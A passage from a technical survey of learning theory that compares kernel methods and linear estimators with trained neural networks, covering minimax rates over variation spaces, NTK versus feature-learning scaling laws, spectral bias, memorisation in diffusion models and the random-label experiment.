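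Their method expands the data in wavelets at many positions and scales and shrinks the coefficients, removing those small enough to be noise. With box-shaped wavelets, only one wavelet per scale straddles a given jump. With 10,000 samples there are about 13 scales, so about 13 of the 10,000 coefficients describe the jump. The labels determine which coefficients the method keeps, whereas a linear estimator must treat the coefficients the same way wherever the jump is.

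For p = 2 the advantage disappears. Cai reviews Mark Pinsker's 1980 theorem that, over a Sobolev ball, the best linear estimator matches the best estimator of any kind as n grows, including the constant. David Donoho, Richard Liu and Brenda MacGibbon extended this to other classes, where the best linear estimator loses at most a factor of 1.25. Their main condition is that if two coefficient sequences belong to the class, so does the sequence whose squares are the averages of their squares. The disc c₁² + c₂² ≤ 1 satisfies this condition, but the diamond |c₁| + |c₂| ≤ 1 does not, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0.71, 0.71). The bias of a linear estimator that shrinks each coefficient separately depends only on the squares of the coefficients, so its worst error over the diamond is as large as over the disc.

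Deep networks can match the nonlinear rates in more dimensions. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018) proves the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)) for d inputs, up to a factor of log² n, including cases with p < 2 where linear estimators cannot attain it. *Estimation error analysis of deep learning on the regression problem* (2020) considers targets whose smoothness varies from place to place. Deep networks can adapt to an unknown location of the roughest point, but linear estimators cannot, because their basis functions are fixed. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019) finds a similar gap between deep networks and linear estimators for targets that depend on only a few directions.

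### Variation spaces

The diamond and the disc also describe the difference between two norms for networks with one hidden layer. Let the neurons be max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − b), where w has length 1 and b is an offset. The variation norm of

f(x) = ∑ⱼ aⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ − bⱼ)

is the smallest possible value of ∑ⱼ|aⱼ| over all ways of writing f in this form. Functions with a finite norm, including limits of such sums, form the variation space, which many authors call a Barron space.

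The RKHS of the NNGP kernel uses the same neurons but starts from a fixed distribution ν over w and b. It consists of the functions

f(x) = ∫ a(w, b) max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − b) dν(w, b),

and its squared norm is the smallest possible ∫a² dν. The variation norm replaces ∫a² dν with ∫|a| dν and also allows all the weight to sit on a single neuron.

A target consisting of a single neuron, which is a ridge function and so varies in only one direction, shows the difference. To approximate it in the RKHS, we spread the weight evenly over all neurons within a small distance δ. If these make up a fraction q of the distribution ν, then a must equal 1/q on them, so ∫|a| dν = 1 but ∫a² dν = 1/q. The direction and offset together have d degrees of freedom, so q is of order δ^d. With ten inputs and δ = 0.1, the squared RKHS norm is on the order of 10 billion, and it tends to infinity as δ shrinks, while the variation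 norm stays at 1.

For functions on a line, the variation norm is ∫|f″|, apart from a term for the straight-line part. If the slope changes by 1 at a constant rate over a length h, ∫|f″| equals 1 for every h, while ∫(f″)² equals 1/h. A sharper bend therefore increases ∫(f″)² but not the variation norm.

Ordinary weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the training error, in effect penalises the variation norm. For c > 0, multiplying a neuron's inner weights w and offset by c and dividing its outer weight v by c leaves the function unchanged. Among these rescalings, v² + ‖w‖² is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals 2|v|‖w‖. Minimising the sum of squares therefore minimises ∑ⱼ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) shows that a sufficiently wide network, trained to the global minimum with weight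 decay on the non-offset weights and with a separate linear term, also solves the variation-norm-penalised problem over the whole variation space. A solution with at most n − d − 1 neurons always exists.

### How fast networks and kernels learn these functions

Over a ball in the variation space, Parhi and Nowak prove that the minimax rate is

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors, and that the penalised network reaches it. For linear estimators, they prove a lower bound of

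n^(−3/(d+3)).

The table gives both exponents and the sample size at which each expression equals 0.01. In reality the constants depend on d.

| Inputs d | Network exponent | Linear exponent | Network, n for 0.01 | Linear, n for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 316 | 464 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 631 | 2,154 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3,455 | 464 million |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 8,744 | 5 × 10⁶⁸ |

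As d grows, the network exponent approaches ½ and the linear exponent approaches 0.

The linear bound already applies to targets with a single neuron. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (2019) explains such results by convexity. A linear estimator's variance does not depend on the target, and its squared bias is convex in the target. A linear estimator with error at most E on every single neuron with weight 1 or −1 therefore has error at most E on every mixture of them, and these mixtures make up the unit ball of the variation space. By the table's calculation, with ten inputs, a fixed kernel needs hundreds of millions of samples to learn the worst single neuron to within 0.01. A search over all single neurons would need on the order of a thousand, since it has only about ten parameters to fit. The exponent 3/(d + 3) is also the Sobolev rate at order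 3/2, the limit of smoothness for a function with a kink.

The RKHS of a ReLU network's NNGP kernel has Sobolev order t = (d + 3)/2 on a d-dimensional input set, so kernel ridge regression learns functions in it at the Sobolev rate n^(−2t/(2t+d)) = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). The network learns functions in the much larger variation space at the same rate.

Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, extend the result to the activations max(0, t)^k. They penalise the path norm, in which each neuron contributes its outer weight times the k-th power of the size of its inner weights and offset. The excess risk is then at most of order

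n^(−(d+2k+1)/(2d+2k+1)) log n,

and they prove a matching lower bound without the logarithm. For k = 1 this is Parhi and Nowak's exponent. With ten inputs, the exponent is 0.57 for ReLU and 0.60 for the squared ReLU. The theorem covers a wide class of noise distributions and also gives minimax rates for ordinary smooth targets, up to a limit on their order.

Li and colleagues' result requires a width of only about n^(d/(2d+2k+1)). For ReLU (k = 1) with d = 10 inputs and n = 10,000 samples, that is about 55 neurons if all constants are 1, whereas the theorem that matches a deep network to its kernel requires 10¹³ or more per layer. However, the small network must be the exact minimiser of the penalised error.

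Parhi and Nowak illustrate the gap in one dimension with a piecewise linear function that oscillates quickly in some places and slowly in others. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, flattened the fast part when its ridge parameter was large and followed the noise in the slow part when it was small. A ReLU network with weight decay fitted both parts. In two dimensions, both methods reproduced a sum of three Gaussian bumps well, but only the network reproduced a triangle wave in a random direction. Parhi and Nowak set the regularisation by hand and compared the plots by eye, so these experiments don't measure the size of the gap. In one dimension, wavelets and older adaptive splines reach the same rate as the network.

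### Weighted variation spaces

The variation norm counts every neuron equally, even one that is zero on almost all of the input domain. In the unit ball, a neuron with offset b = 1 − h is nonzero only on a cap of height h. The cap's volume is of order h^((d+1)/2) and the neuron's value there is at most h, so its mean square is of order h^((d+5)/2). In two dimensions with h = 0.01, this is about 10^(−7), but the neuron adds as much to the norm as one whose kink runs through the centre.

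In *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023) give smaller weights to neurons near the boundary of the region. The resulting space is strictly larger than the unweighted one, yet networks with m neurons approximate its functions at the same rate. The weights depend on the shape of the region, so a ball and a cube have different spaces. These results concern how well a network of a given size can approximate a function, not how many samples it takes to find that network.

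### Depth and the sawtooth

Composing functions can create high frequencies cheaply. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU neurons compute it:

2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

Applying the map L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth, so with L = 12, 24 neurons produce 2,048 teeth. Ganguli and Constantinescu, in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, use this function to separate deep networks from the neural tangent kernel in one dimension.

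Ganguli and Constantinescu consider networks with L layers of width w whose layerwise variation norms sum to at most R. For noise of variance comparable to R², they show that the minimax error from n samples lies between multiples of Lw²R²/n and L²w²R²/n, up to logarithms. The sawtooth has w = 2 and R = 6L, so the number of samples needed for a fixed error grows at most like L⁴. The NTK space on the circle is H¹, where the squared norm of the sawtooth grows like 4^L, and they conclude that kernel regression with the NTK needs on the order of 4^L samples.

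The 4^L figure is too high, because the proof applies a lower bound for the worst function with a given norm to one particular function. With α = 2 and r = 1, the usual rate formula makes the sample size proportional to the norm, not its square, which gives 2^L. Counting modes gives the same answer, because the sawtooth's main frequency is 2^(L−1), there are 2^L + 1 Fourier modes up to that frequency, and the learnabilities of all modes add up to at most n. The requirement is still exponential in L, but with all constants set to 1, 2^L exceeds L⁴ only for depths above 16, while 4^L exceeds it for depths above 4.

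The network that would outperform the kernel is also hard to find by training. For L of 5 or more, every attempt to train a network on the sawtooth ended with a test error of about 1/12, the same as predicting the mean, including attempts with residual connections, smooth activations and several optimisers. At L = 5 the main frequency is only 16, and by the learnability formula an H¹ kernel reaches a learnability of ½ with about 50 noiseless samples, so the fixed kernel is the better practical method at that depth.

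### Products of a few inputs

A sparse parity is the product of k of the d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. For these functions, gradient descent does find the features. *A Function-Space Dichotomy* compares the NTK of a depth-4 network with a ReLU network that has one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The table gives the median squared error on new inputs over three runs, where predicting zero gives an error of 1.

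| Inputs d | Factors k | Samples n | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

Ganguli and Constantinescu report that the network's error is four to six orders of magnitude smaller than the kernel's, but that figure describes the case with 30 inputs and four factors. With 50 inputs and four factors, the error is only 16 times smaller.

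The kernel cannot do much better here with any ridge parameter, for the same reason as with the parity of all inputs. The 27,405 products of four of the 30 inputs are equally learnable, so with 10,000 samples each has a learnability of at most 0.36, and the error is at least about 0.4. Lowering this bound to 0.01 takes about 25,000 samples.

Theory confirms that trained networks can learn the product of two inputs with fewer samples than kernels need. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that learning this function from d inputs takes on the order of d² samples in the kernel regime, and that Matus Telgarsky reduced this to order d for training outside that regime. With 1,000 inputs, that is a million samples versus a thousand, ignoring constants. For products of k inputs with larger k, *Hidden Progress* proves that stochastic gradient descent succeeds in a number of steps close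 to known lower bounds, but its guarantees on the number of samples are worse than those from the kernel analysis.

The gap closes when the target has only low frequencies. Ganguli and Constantinescu also fitted cos(kπx) for k from 1 to 5 without noise. With 50 samples and k = 1, a network of width 2,048 had an error of 2.5 × 10^(−6), compared with 3.4 × 10^(−5) for the kernel. With 5,000 samples, the kernel had the lower error, about 10^(−11) compared with 10^(−7) for the network. Even slight label noise would hide a difference that small.

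### When feature learning needs more samples

Feature learning can also slow learning down. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, compare the two kinds of training on the unit sphere. The inputs are uniform on its d-dimensional surface, the labels are noiseless and the target is a random function with smoothness t that varies equally in all directions. In the kernel regime the network is the minimum-norm interpolant for the NTK. With feature learning it is the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and it has no offsets. In both cases the error falls like n^(−β), where

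β = min(2d + 2, 2t)/d for the NTK and
β = min(d + 3, 2t)/d with feature learning.

For rough targets, with t at most (d + 3)/2, the error decays with the same exponent in the kernel regime and with feature learning. For smoother targets, it decays faster in the kernel regime whenever d is at least 2. With d = 4 and a very smooth target, doubling the sample divides the error by 5.7 in the kernel regime and by 3.4 with feature learning. With d = 10, the factors are 4.6 and 2.5.

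The cause is the same sparsity that helps with ridge functions. The interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights uses at most n neurons, so its error cannot fall faster than the error of the best n-neuron approximation to the target. Squaring Parhi and Nowak's bound for approximation by n neurons gives n^(−(d+3)/d), the same exponent. The kernel solution combines infinitely many neurons and is smoother.

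A constant target on the sphere is an example of this. A ReLU network without offsets needs neurons in all directions to represent a constant. When Petrini and colleagues trained on such a target, the neurons instead gathered in a few directions, and the fitted function had a kink for each. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions on spheres of dimension 1, 2 and 4, apart from a gap on the circle at large n that shrank with longer training. The formulas for β come from asymptotic arguments rather than complete proofs. For smooth activations, Petrini and colleagues expect the difference to appear in the constants instead of the exponent.

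They also found that fully connected networks had a lower test error in the kernel regime than with feature learning on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. To find out why, they deformed each test image smoothly, moving every pixel by about one position, and divided the mean squared change in the output by the change under random noise of the same size. This ratio was consistently smaller in the kernel regime. Small deformations rarely change what an image shows, so a good predictor's output should barely change under them.

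The measurement shows that the kernel predictors are smoother along deformations, but not that this smoothness causes their lower error. Feature learning also made the networks less sensitive to uninformative pixels near the edges of images, but this benefit did not make up for the loss. Convolutional networks, by contrast, become more stable under deformations during training, and learning features improves their accuracy. Petrini and colleagues regard the reason as unexplained.

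### Guarantees for the best network and for the trained one

The rates for variation and Besov spaces apply to a network that minimises the training error, with or without a penalty, over a whole class of networks. This minimisation is not convex in the weights, and no theorem cited here guarantees that gradient descent reaches the minimum. Parhi and Nowak mention greedy algorithms that build the network step by step as an alternative. The same limitation applies to the polynomial sample size for the sawtooth, where gradient descent failed in practice.

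In the kernel regime, gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network attains the kernel's minimax rate. If the network's initial output is zero, the lower bounds for linear estimators also apply to it.

Outside the kernel regime, products of two inputs are one of the few cases where results have been proved for networks trained by gradient descent. Experiments suggest that the theory of minimisers sometimes applies to trained networks too. Petrini and colleagues found that gradient descent would take too long to reach the exact solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. But networks trained without a penalty from very small initial weights still ended up with a number of distinct neurons proportional to n, and their errors followed the predicted exponents.

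## Measurements on trained networks

Practical networks do not exactly minimise the training error and are not wide enough for the kernel-regime guarantees, so experiments are needed to find out how far either theory describes them. Researchers have measured how fast the error of these networks falls, which parts of a target function they learn first, and how they compare with their own tangent kernels.

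### A solvable model whose kernel grows

Bordelon and colleagues built a model of feature learning that is simple enough to solve. It starts from the NTK of an infinitely wide network at initialisation. Let ψⱼ(x) = √μⱼ·eⱼ(x) be the j-th eigenfunction of this kernel, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The model is

f(x) = (1/N) ∑ᵢ wᵢ ∑ⱼ Aᵢⱼ ψⱼ(x).

The matrix A mixes the ψⱼ into N features, the weights wᵢ combine these features into an output, and N stands for the number of parameters. Each training step uses a fresh batch of B samples, so the model has seen tB samples after t steps. A constant γ controls how fast A changes. When γ = 0, the features stay fixed and the model is in the kernel regime. When γ > 0, the kernel changes during training, but the features remain combinations of the N initial ones.

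Suppose the kernel has capacity exponent α and the target has source exponent r < 1. For large N and B, the loss then falls like

t^(−r) in the kernel regime and t^(−2r/(1+r)) with feature learning.

For r > 1 the loss falls like t^(−r) in both cases, and feature learning improves only the constant.

By time t, gradient flow in the kernel regime has learned the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/α) modes. The remaining loss is of order (t^(1/α))^(−αr) = t^(−r). With feature learning, the kernel grows with the norm of the learned function, because the output is a product of two layers and both have to grow. The kernel levels off if r > 1, since the target then has a finite norm. If r < 1, the target lies outside the RKHS, so the norm and the kernel keep growing as the model learns more modes. In this case, when the loss falls like t^(−χ), the kernel grows like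 t^(1−χ), and training for time t achieves what the initial kernel would achieve in time t^(2−χ). The loss is therefore of order t^(−r(2−χ)), and solving χ = r(2 − χ) gives χ = 2r/(1 + r).

For r = 0.25 the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so halving the loss takes 5.7 times as many steps instead of 16. The faster decay begins after about γ^(−1/(1−χ)) steps, or roughly 2,000 steps for γ = 0.01 if all other constants are 1. Learning a mode with eigenvalue μ takes time of order μ^(−1/(2−χ)), which approaches μ^(−1/2) as r tends to zero. Karkada and colleagues measured this μ^(−1/2) scaling when they trained networks on single Hermite polynomials.

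A finite model adds three terms to the loss. Having only N features adds an error of order N^(−α·min(2, r)). The random initial features add (1/N)·t^(−(1−1/α)), and small batches add (η/B)·t^(−(2−1/α)), where η is the learning rate. For r < 1, feature learning multiplies the time exponents in the last two terms by 2/(1 + r). These terms determine the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation C = N·t between N and t. Bordelon and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the two terms that dominate the loss at the best split. The last two columns give the exponent with which the loss then falls as C grows.

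| Regime | Range of r | Terms in balance | Kernel regime | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | r < 1 | Steps, parameters | αr/(α + 1) | 2αr/(α(1 + r) + 2) |
| Easy | 1 < r < 2 − 1/α | Steps, initial features | αr/(αr + 1) | Same |
| Super-easy | r > 2 − 1/α | Initial features, batch noise | 1 − 1/(2α) | Same |

With α = 2 and r = 0.25, the exponent rises from 0.167 to 0.222, so halving the loss takes about 23 times the computation instead of 64 times. The best model size also grows with training time t like t^0.8 instead of t^0.5.

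### Exponents on the circle, on images and on text

Real networks are nonlinear, so the exponents of this model might not apply to them. Bordelon and colleagues first trained networks of depth 4 and width 512 on inputs from a circle, with the activation max(0, z)^q and the target ∑ₖ k^(−p) cos(kθ). Here α = 2q and r = (2p − 1)/(2q), so they could vary r by changing either the target or the activation. For p = 1, for example, r is 0.5 with ReLU and 0.25 with squared ReLU, and the predicted exponents are 0.67 and 0.4. The measured loss curves followed the predicted power laws closely. For r above 1, feature learning left the exponent unchanged, as the model predicts.

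Bordelon and colleagues needed millions of images because each training step uses new data, so they drew a larger version of MNIST from a generative model and used the synthetic images of CIFAR-5M. On the digits, the initial kernel of a small convolutional network gave r = 0.3, so the predicted exponent with feature learning is 0.46. The measured loss agreed well with this prediction. On CIFAR-5M, the eigenvalues of a deep residual network's kernel fell like j^(−2), and the part of the target beyond mode j shrank like j^(−0.15), so r was about 0.075. The loss first followed the predicted exponent of 0.14 and later fell faster, especially when γ was large. Bordelon and colleagues suspect the mismatch comes from the assumption that learned features are combinations of the initial ones.

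They also trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word in web text. The theory assumes squared error, so it does not cover this experiment. The exponent with feature learning was roughly twice that in the kernel regime, as expected for small r, although the fit was good only at early times. For this comparison they used r(2 − r), which is close to 2r/(1 + r) when r is small.

Both image tasks have r well below 1, as do the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks on which other researchers measured source exponents for kernel ridge regression. If the power laws continue beyond the measured range, the targets have infinite RKHS norm. Every bound that contains this norm, including the n^(−1/2) guarantee for kernel methods, then gives no information. At r = 0.075, halving the loss in the kernel regime takes about 10,000 times as many steps. With feature learning, the predicted factor is about 140.

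Two later theories derive power laws without needing a fixed kernel. In *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), a network that starts from very small weights learns one feature at a time, each in a sudden step. If the growth rates and strengths of the features follow power laws, the steps together produce a power-law loss with a predictable exponent. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses scaling arguments instead of exact solutions to predict when a Bayesian network begins to learn features, and tests them on fully connected networks, attention heads and convolutional networks.

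### Which frequencies a network learns first

Spectral bias has been easier to confirm than the exponents. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50, using 200 evenly spaced points. They tracked the ratio of the network's amplitude to the target's at each frequency. The network learned the waves from lowest to highest frequency, even when the target amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Kernel theory predicts that amplitude doesn't affect this order, because gradient flow learns the fraction 1 − e^(−μτ) of each mode, whatever its size.

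*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that very wide networks learn in this way, at speeds set by the NTK eigenvalues. Rahaman and colleagues had explained the order of the frequencies differently, arguing that high frequencies in a ReLU network require large weights, which gradient descent can increase only gradually.

The same paper also tested MNIST, where a Fourier transform over 784 inputs is infeasible. It added a wave β·sin(k‖x‖) to the labels of two digit classes and varied the frequency k and amplitude β. A low-frequency wave raised the validation error, and a larger amplitude raised it further. A high-frequency wave hardly affected the best validation error during training, because the network learned the digits first and fitted the wave later. The validation error therefore fell early and then rose, so early stopping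 helps in this case.

Image classifiers also show spectral bias, but it differs between parts of the input space. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used a similar test on CIFAR-10, with waves added to the labels of all ten classes. Networks fitted the low-frequency waves almost immediately but had not fitted the highest-frequency ones after 250 passes through the data. They also blended pairs of test images in small steps and computed how much of the variation in the classifier's output was at high frequency. During training, the output became smoother along paths between images of the same class and less smooth along paths between images of different classes.

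Across six CIFAR-10 architectures, the more accurate models likewise had lower frequencies within classes and higher frequencies between classes and overall. Longer training, more data and better data augmentation produced the same changes in frequency. A single smoothness norm over the whole input space cannot describe this pattern, since the better classifier may well have the larger norm. The classifiers resemble the square wave more than a function of uniform smoothness.

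Architecture also affects spectral bias. *Spectral Energy Centroid* (2026) measures this bias in networks that represent a single image by mapping pixel positions to colours. Deeper networks favoured higher frequencies, while width had a negligible effect for most architectures. Adding layers also shifts the ReLU tangent kernel towards higher frequencies.

Spectral bias does not explain every failure to generalise. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) studies networks that map the data of a differential equation to its solution. These networks compute the solution as a sum of modes, so the error of each mode can be measured separately. Training and test errors were usually small for low-frequency modes and large for high-frequency ones. For an advection-diffusion equation, however, the frequency hardly varied between modes, and the network overfitted all of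 them. It may have been able to memorise the training data because the problem had exactly as many modes as the network.

### Image generators that learn first and copy later

Spectral bias has practical consequences for models that generate images. Flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, generate images by learning a velocity that carries random noise to images. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) finds that generated images contain too much low-frequency content compared with real ones. In a smaller test, a fully connected network trained to generate images with exactly two frequencies quickly learned the low one, but the high one remained absent throughout training.

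The bias also delays copying in diffusion models. The function that minimises the training loss exactly reproduces the training images, yet in practice the models first generate new images and copy only much later in training. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the delay to the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The training set contains n images in d dimensions, each with m noisy copies. In the kernel regime with n much larger than d, this repetition splits the relevant eigenvalues into two groups. The large ones, of order nm/d, correspond to the overall structure of the data. The small ones, of order m, correspond to differences between noisy copies of the same image and do not appear when m = 1. Gradient flow learns a mode in time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so copying starts later than learning by a factor of about n/d, or about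 100 for 100,000 images of 1,024 pixels.

Urfin and colleagues tested this on CelebA face photographs reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. They used the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, kept only the r largest eigenvalues, and varied both r and the number of training images n, which ranged from 256 to 3,072. For each setting they measured the quality of the generated faces and the fraction that copied a training image. Quality improved at about the same r for every n, whereas copying began at an r proportional to n. With enough images, the model generated new faces of good quality over a wide range of r. The first group contained about n eigenvalues, although the theory for unstructured data predicts d, the data dimension. They attribute the mismatch to the unequal variances and low intrinsic dimension of images.

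They then trained a finite U-Net, a standard network for image generation, with feature learning on 256 images. Its kernel changed throughout training, but the gap near the 256th eigenvalue persisted, while the fraction of copies rose from 0 to 0.86. To test whether the small eigenvalues cause the copying, they added a weight penalty whose strength followed the 256th eigenvalue, which damped the modes below the gap. The fraction of copies stayed at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.5 without the penalty, and the test loss did not get worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the part of the spectrum they suspected, but it comes from a single small dataset.

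### Finite networks against their own tangent kernels

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares a convolutional network with its NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK on the task of distinguishing dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. All three use the same optimiser, so that they would agree at infinite width. The paper fits a power law n^(−b) to the test error of each. The table shows the exponent b and the increase in data that halves the error.

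| Method | Exponent b | Factor in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| NTK at initialisation, finite width | 0.185 | 42 |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 |
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 | 9.6 |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12.3 |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12.0 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 8.0 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 14.1 |
| Full batches | 0.294 | 10.6 |
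| No momentum | 0.310 | 9.4 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 | 10.7 |

The network beat both kernels in every variant, so the gap does not depend on one training recipe. Because all three methods agree at infinite width, the network must get worse once it is wide enough. With 4,000 samples, its error first fell with width, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. On house numbers, Vyas and colleagues used only 1,000 samples, which let them test up to 4,096 channels, and the deterioration was stronger. The deterioration occurs with the parameter scaling that leads to the kernel regime.

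They also extracted the NTK at the end of training. Fitting this final kernel to the same n samples gave nearly the same error as the network, so the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage. However, no single final kernel reproduced the network's learning curve. The kernel from training on 64,000 samples had an exponent of only 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network, although its error was lower than that of the kernel from 16,000 samples. The final kernel kept improving with more training samples, up to about a million. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) tracks the same kind of kernel and finds that more data reduces its effective rank, which roughly counts the directions in which the kernel is large.

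The kernel also improves throughout training. For the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the test error of kernels extracted at successive times fell as a power of training time. Earlier researchers had reported that the kernel changes rapidly and then slowly, but Vyas and colleagues found no slowdown on logarithmic axes.

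Accuracy is only one prediction of the kernel regime. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested three others at practical widths:

- **Fast optimisation.** A network near its kernel should train quickly with natural gradient descent, a method that takes curvature into account. The theory requires that the gradients of the output change little during training, and one ratio that measures the change must stay below ½. For 16 samples and a network with one hidden layer, it remained above ½ even at width 10⁷. The change shrinks like m^(−1/6) with width m, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times the width. For convolutional networks on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was many orders of magnitude too large.
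- **Reliable uncertainty.** Some algorithms for sequential decisions use the NTK to decide how much to explore. The amount of exploration that the theory prescribes was so large that the algorithm often did no better than random choice. A small constant did much better.
- **Less forgetting.** Wide networks should retain old tasks when they learn new ones, because their weights barely move. This held for small networks with one hidden layer. In convolutional networks, forgetting decreased with width only when training stopped early, and the reason was that those networks had learned each task less well in the first place.

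### Where kernels keep up, and what a changing kernel indicates

Kernels perform about as well as networks on some tasks. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with its NTK and found similar errors up to about 10,000 samples. On functions that depend on a few directions of the input, or that build up products one factor at a time, the network outperformed the kernel by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 samples. The CIFAR-10 result contrasts with that of Vyas and colleagues, but they fitted exponents on a different task with a different network, and two curves that are close at small n can still diverge later.

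Petrini and colleagues found that fully connected networks can perform worse than their kernels on images. Architecture can also make a fixed kernel much better. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input. The kernel needs no feature learning in this case because the network's structure already matches the target.

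Göring and colleagues question the common inference from such comparisons that a network whose kernel changes a lot must have learned useful features. They define the feature learning gap as the test error of the NTK minus that of the network, and the strength of feature learning as the distance between the NTK before and after training. They trained the same networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by similar amounts for both sets of labels, although shuffled labels have no pattern to learn.

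On the functions built from products, the kernel seemed to change more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 samples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely unchanged. A measure based on the last layer's features also failed to distinguish true from shuffled labels. With 20,000 samples, the test loss was 2 × 10^(−7) for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones, a difference that any measure of useful features should reflect. The size of a kernel's change therefore shows only that training has left the kernel regime.

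### The random-label experiment

Random labels also pose a problem for explanations that rely on a restricted class of functions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 both with the true labels and with random ones, keeping the architecture, optimiser and settings the same. The table shows accuracies in per cent for runs without data augmentation or weight decay, where guessing scores 10.

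| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

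Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million images randomly labelled with 1,000 classes.

Many classical guarantees bound the gap between test and training error using the function class, the inputs and n, but not the labels. The Inception network had zero training error and about 90% test error on random labels, so any such bound for its class must be at least about 0.9. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the test error was about 14%. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs, is close to its maximum of 1 for such networks. These bounds also cannot explain why Inception reached 86% test accuracy on the true labels and a fully connected network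 of similar size only 52%, since both fitted the random labels perfectly.

Explicit regularisation does not resolve the problem. Without random cropping and weight decay, the accuracy of the Inception network fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%, and with weight decay it still fitted random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that the learning algorithm has no simple model class and still generalises well. The argument does not exclude bounds that depend on the learned function, such as those based on its norm. Fitting random labels generally requires a function with a larger norm, so the norm can in principle distinguish random labels from true ones. But for noisy labels such bounds can increase with n while the excess risk stays constant.

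### Whether alignment supplies the missing part

Like these networks, the minimum-norm interpolant of a kernel without a ridge can fit any labels, provided the kernel matrix G is invertible. For kernels, the learning-curve equations explain why the test error still depends on the labels. With eigenvalues μⱼ = j^(−2) and 100 samples, the predicted test error is about 10^(−7) if the target is the first eigenfunction. If the labels are independent noise with variance 1, it is about 2, which is worse than predicting zero. The kernel is the same and the training error is zero in both cases, so the difference comes from the target's position in the kernel's spectrum.

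*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) attributes generalisation to the kernel's spectral bias and its alignment with the target. Alignment means that the target's variance lies mostly in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. True image labels have a good share of their variance there, whereas random labels spread it evenly over all n eigenvectors of G. Quantitative tests, including the learning curves that Karkada and colleagues predicted for real images, support this explanation for kernel regression. Göring and colleagues found that the alignment of the NTK with the labels predicts how closely the kernel matches the network's performance on CIFAR-10.

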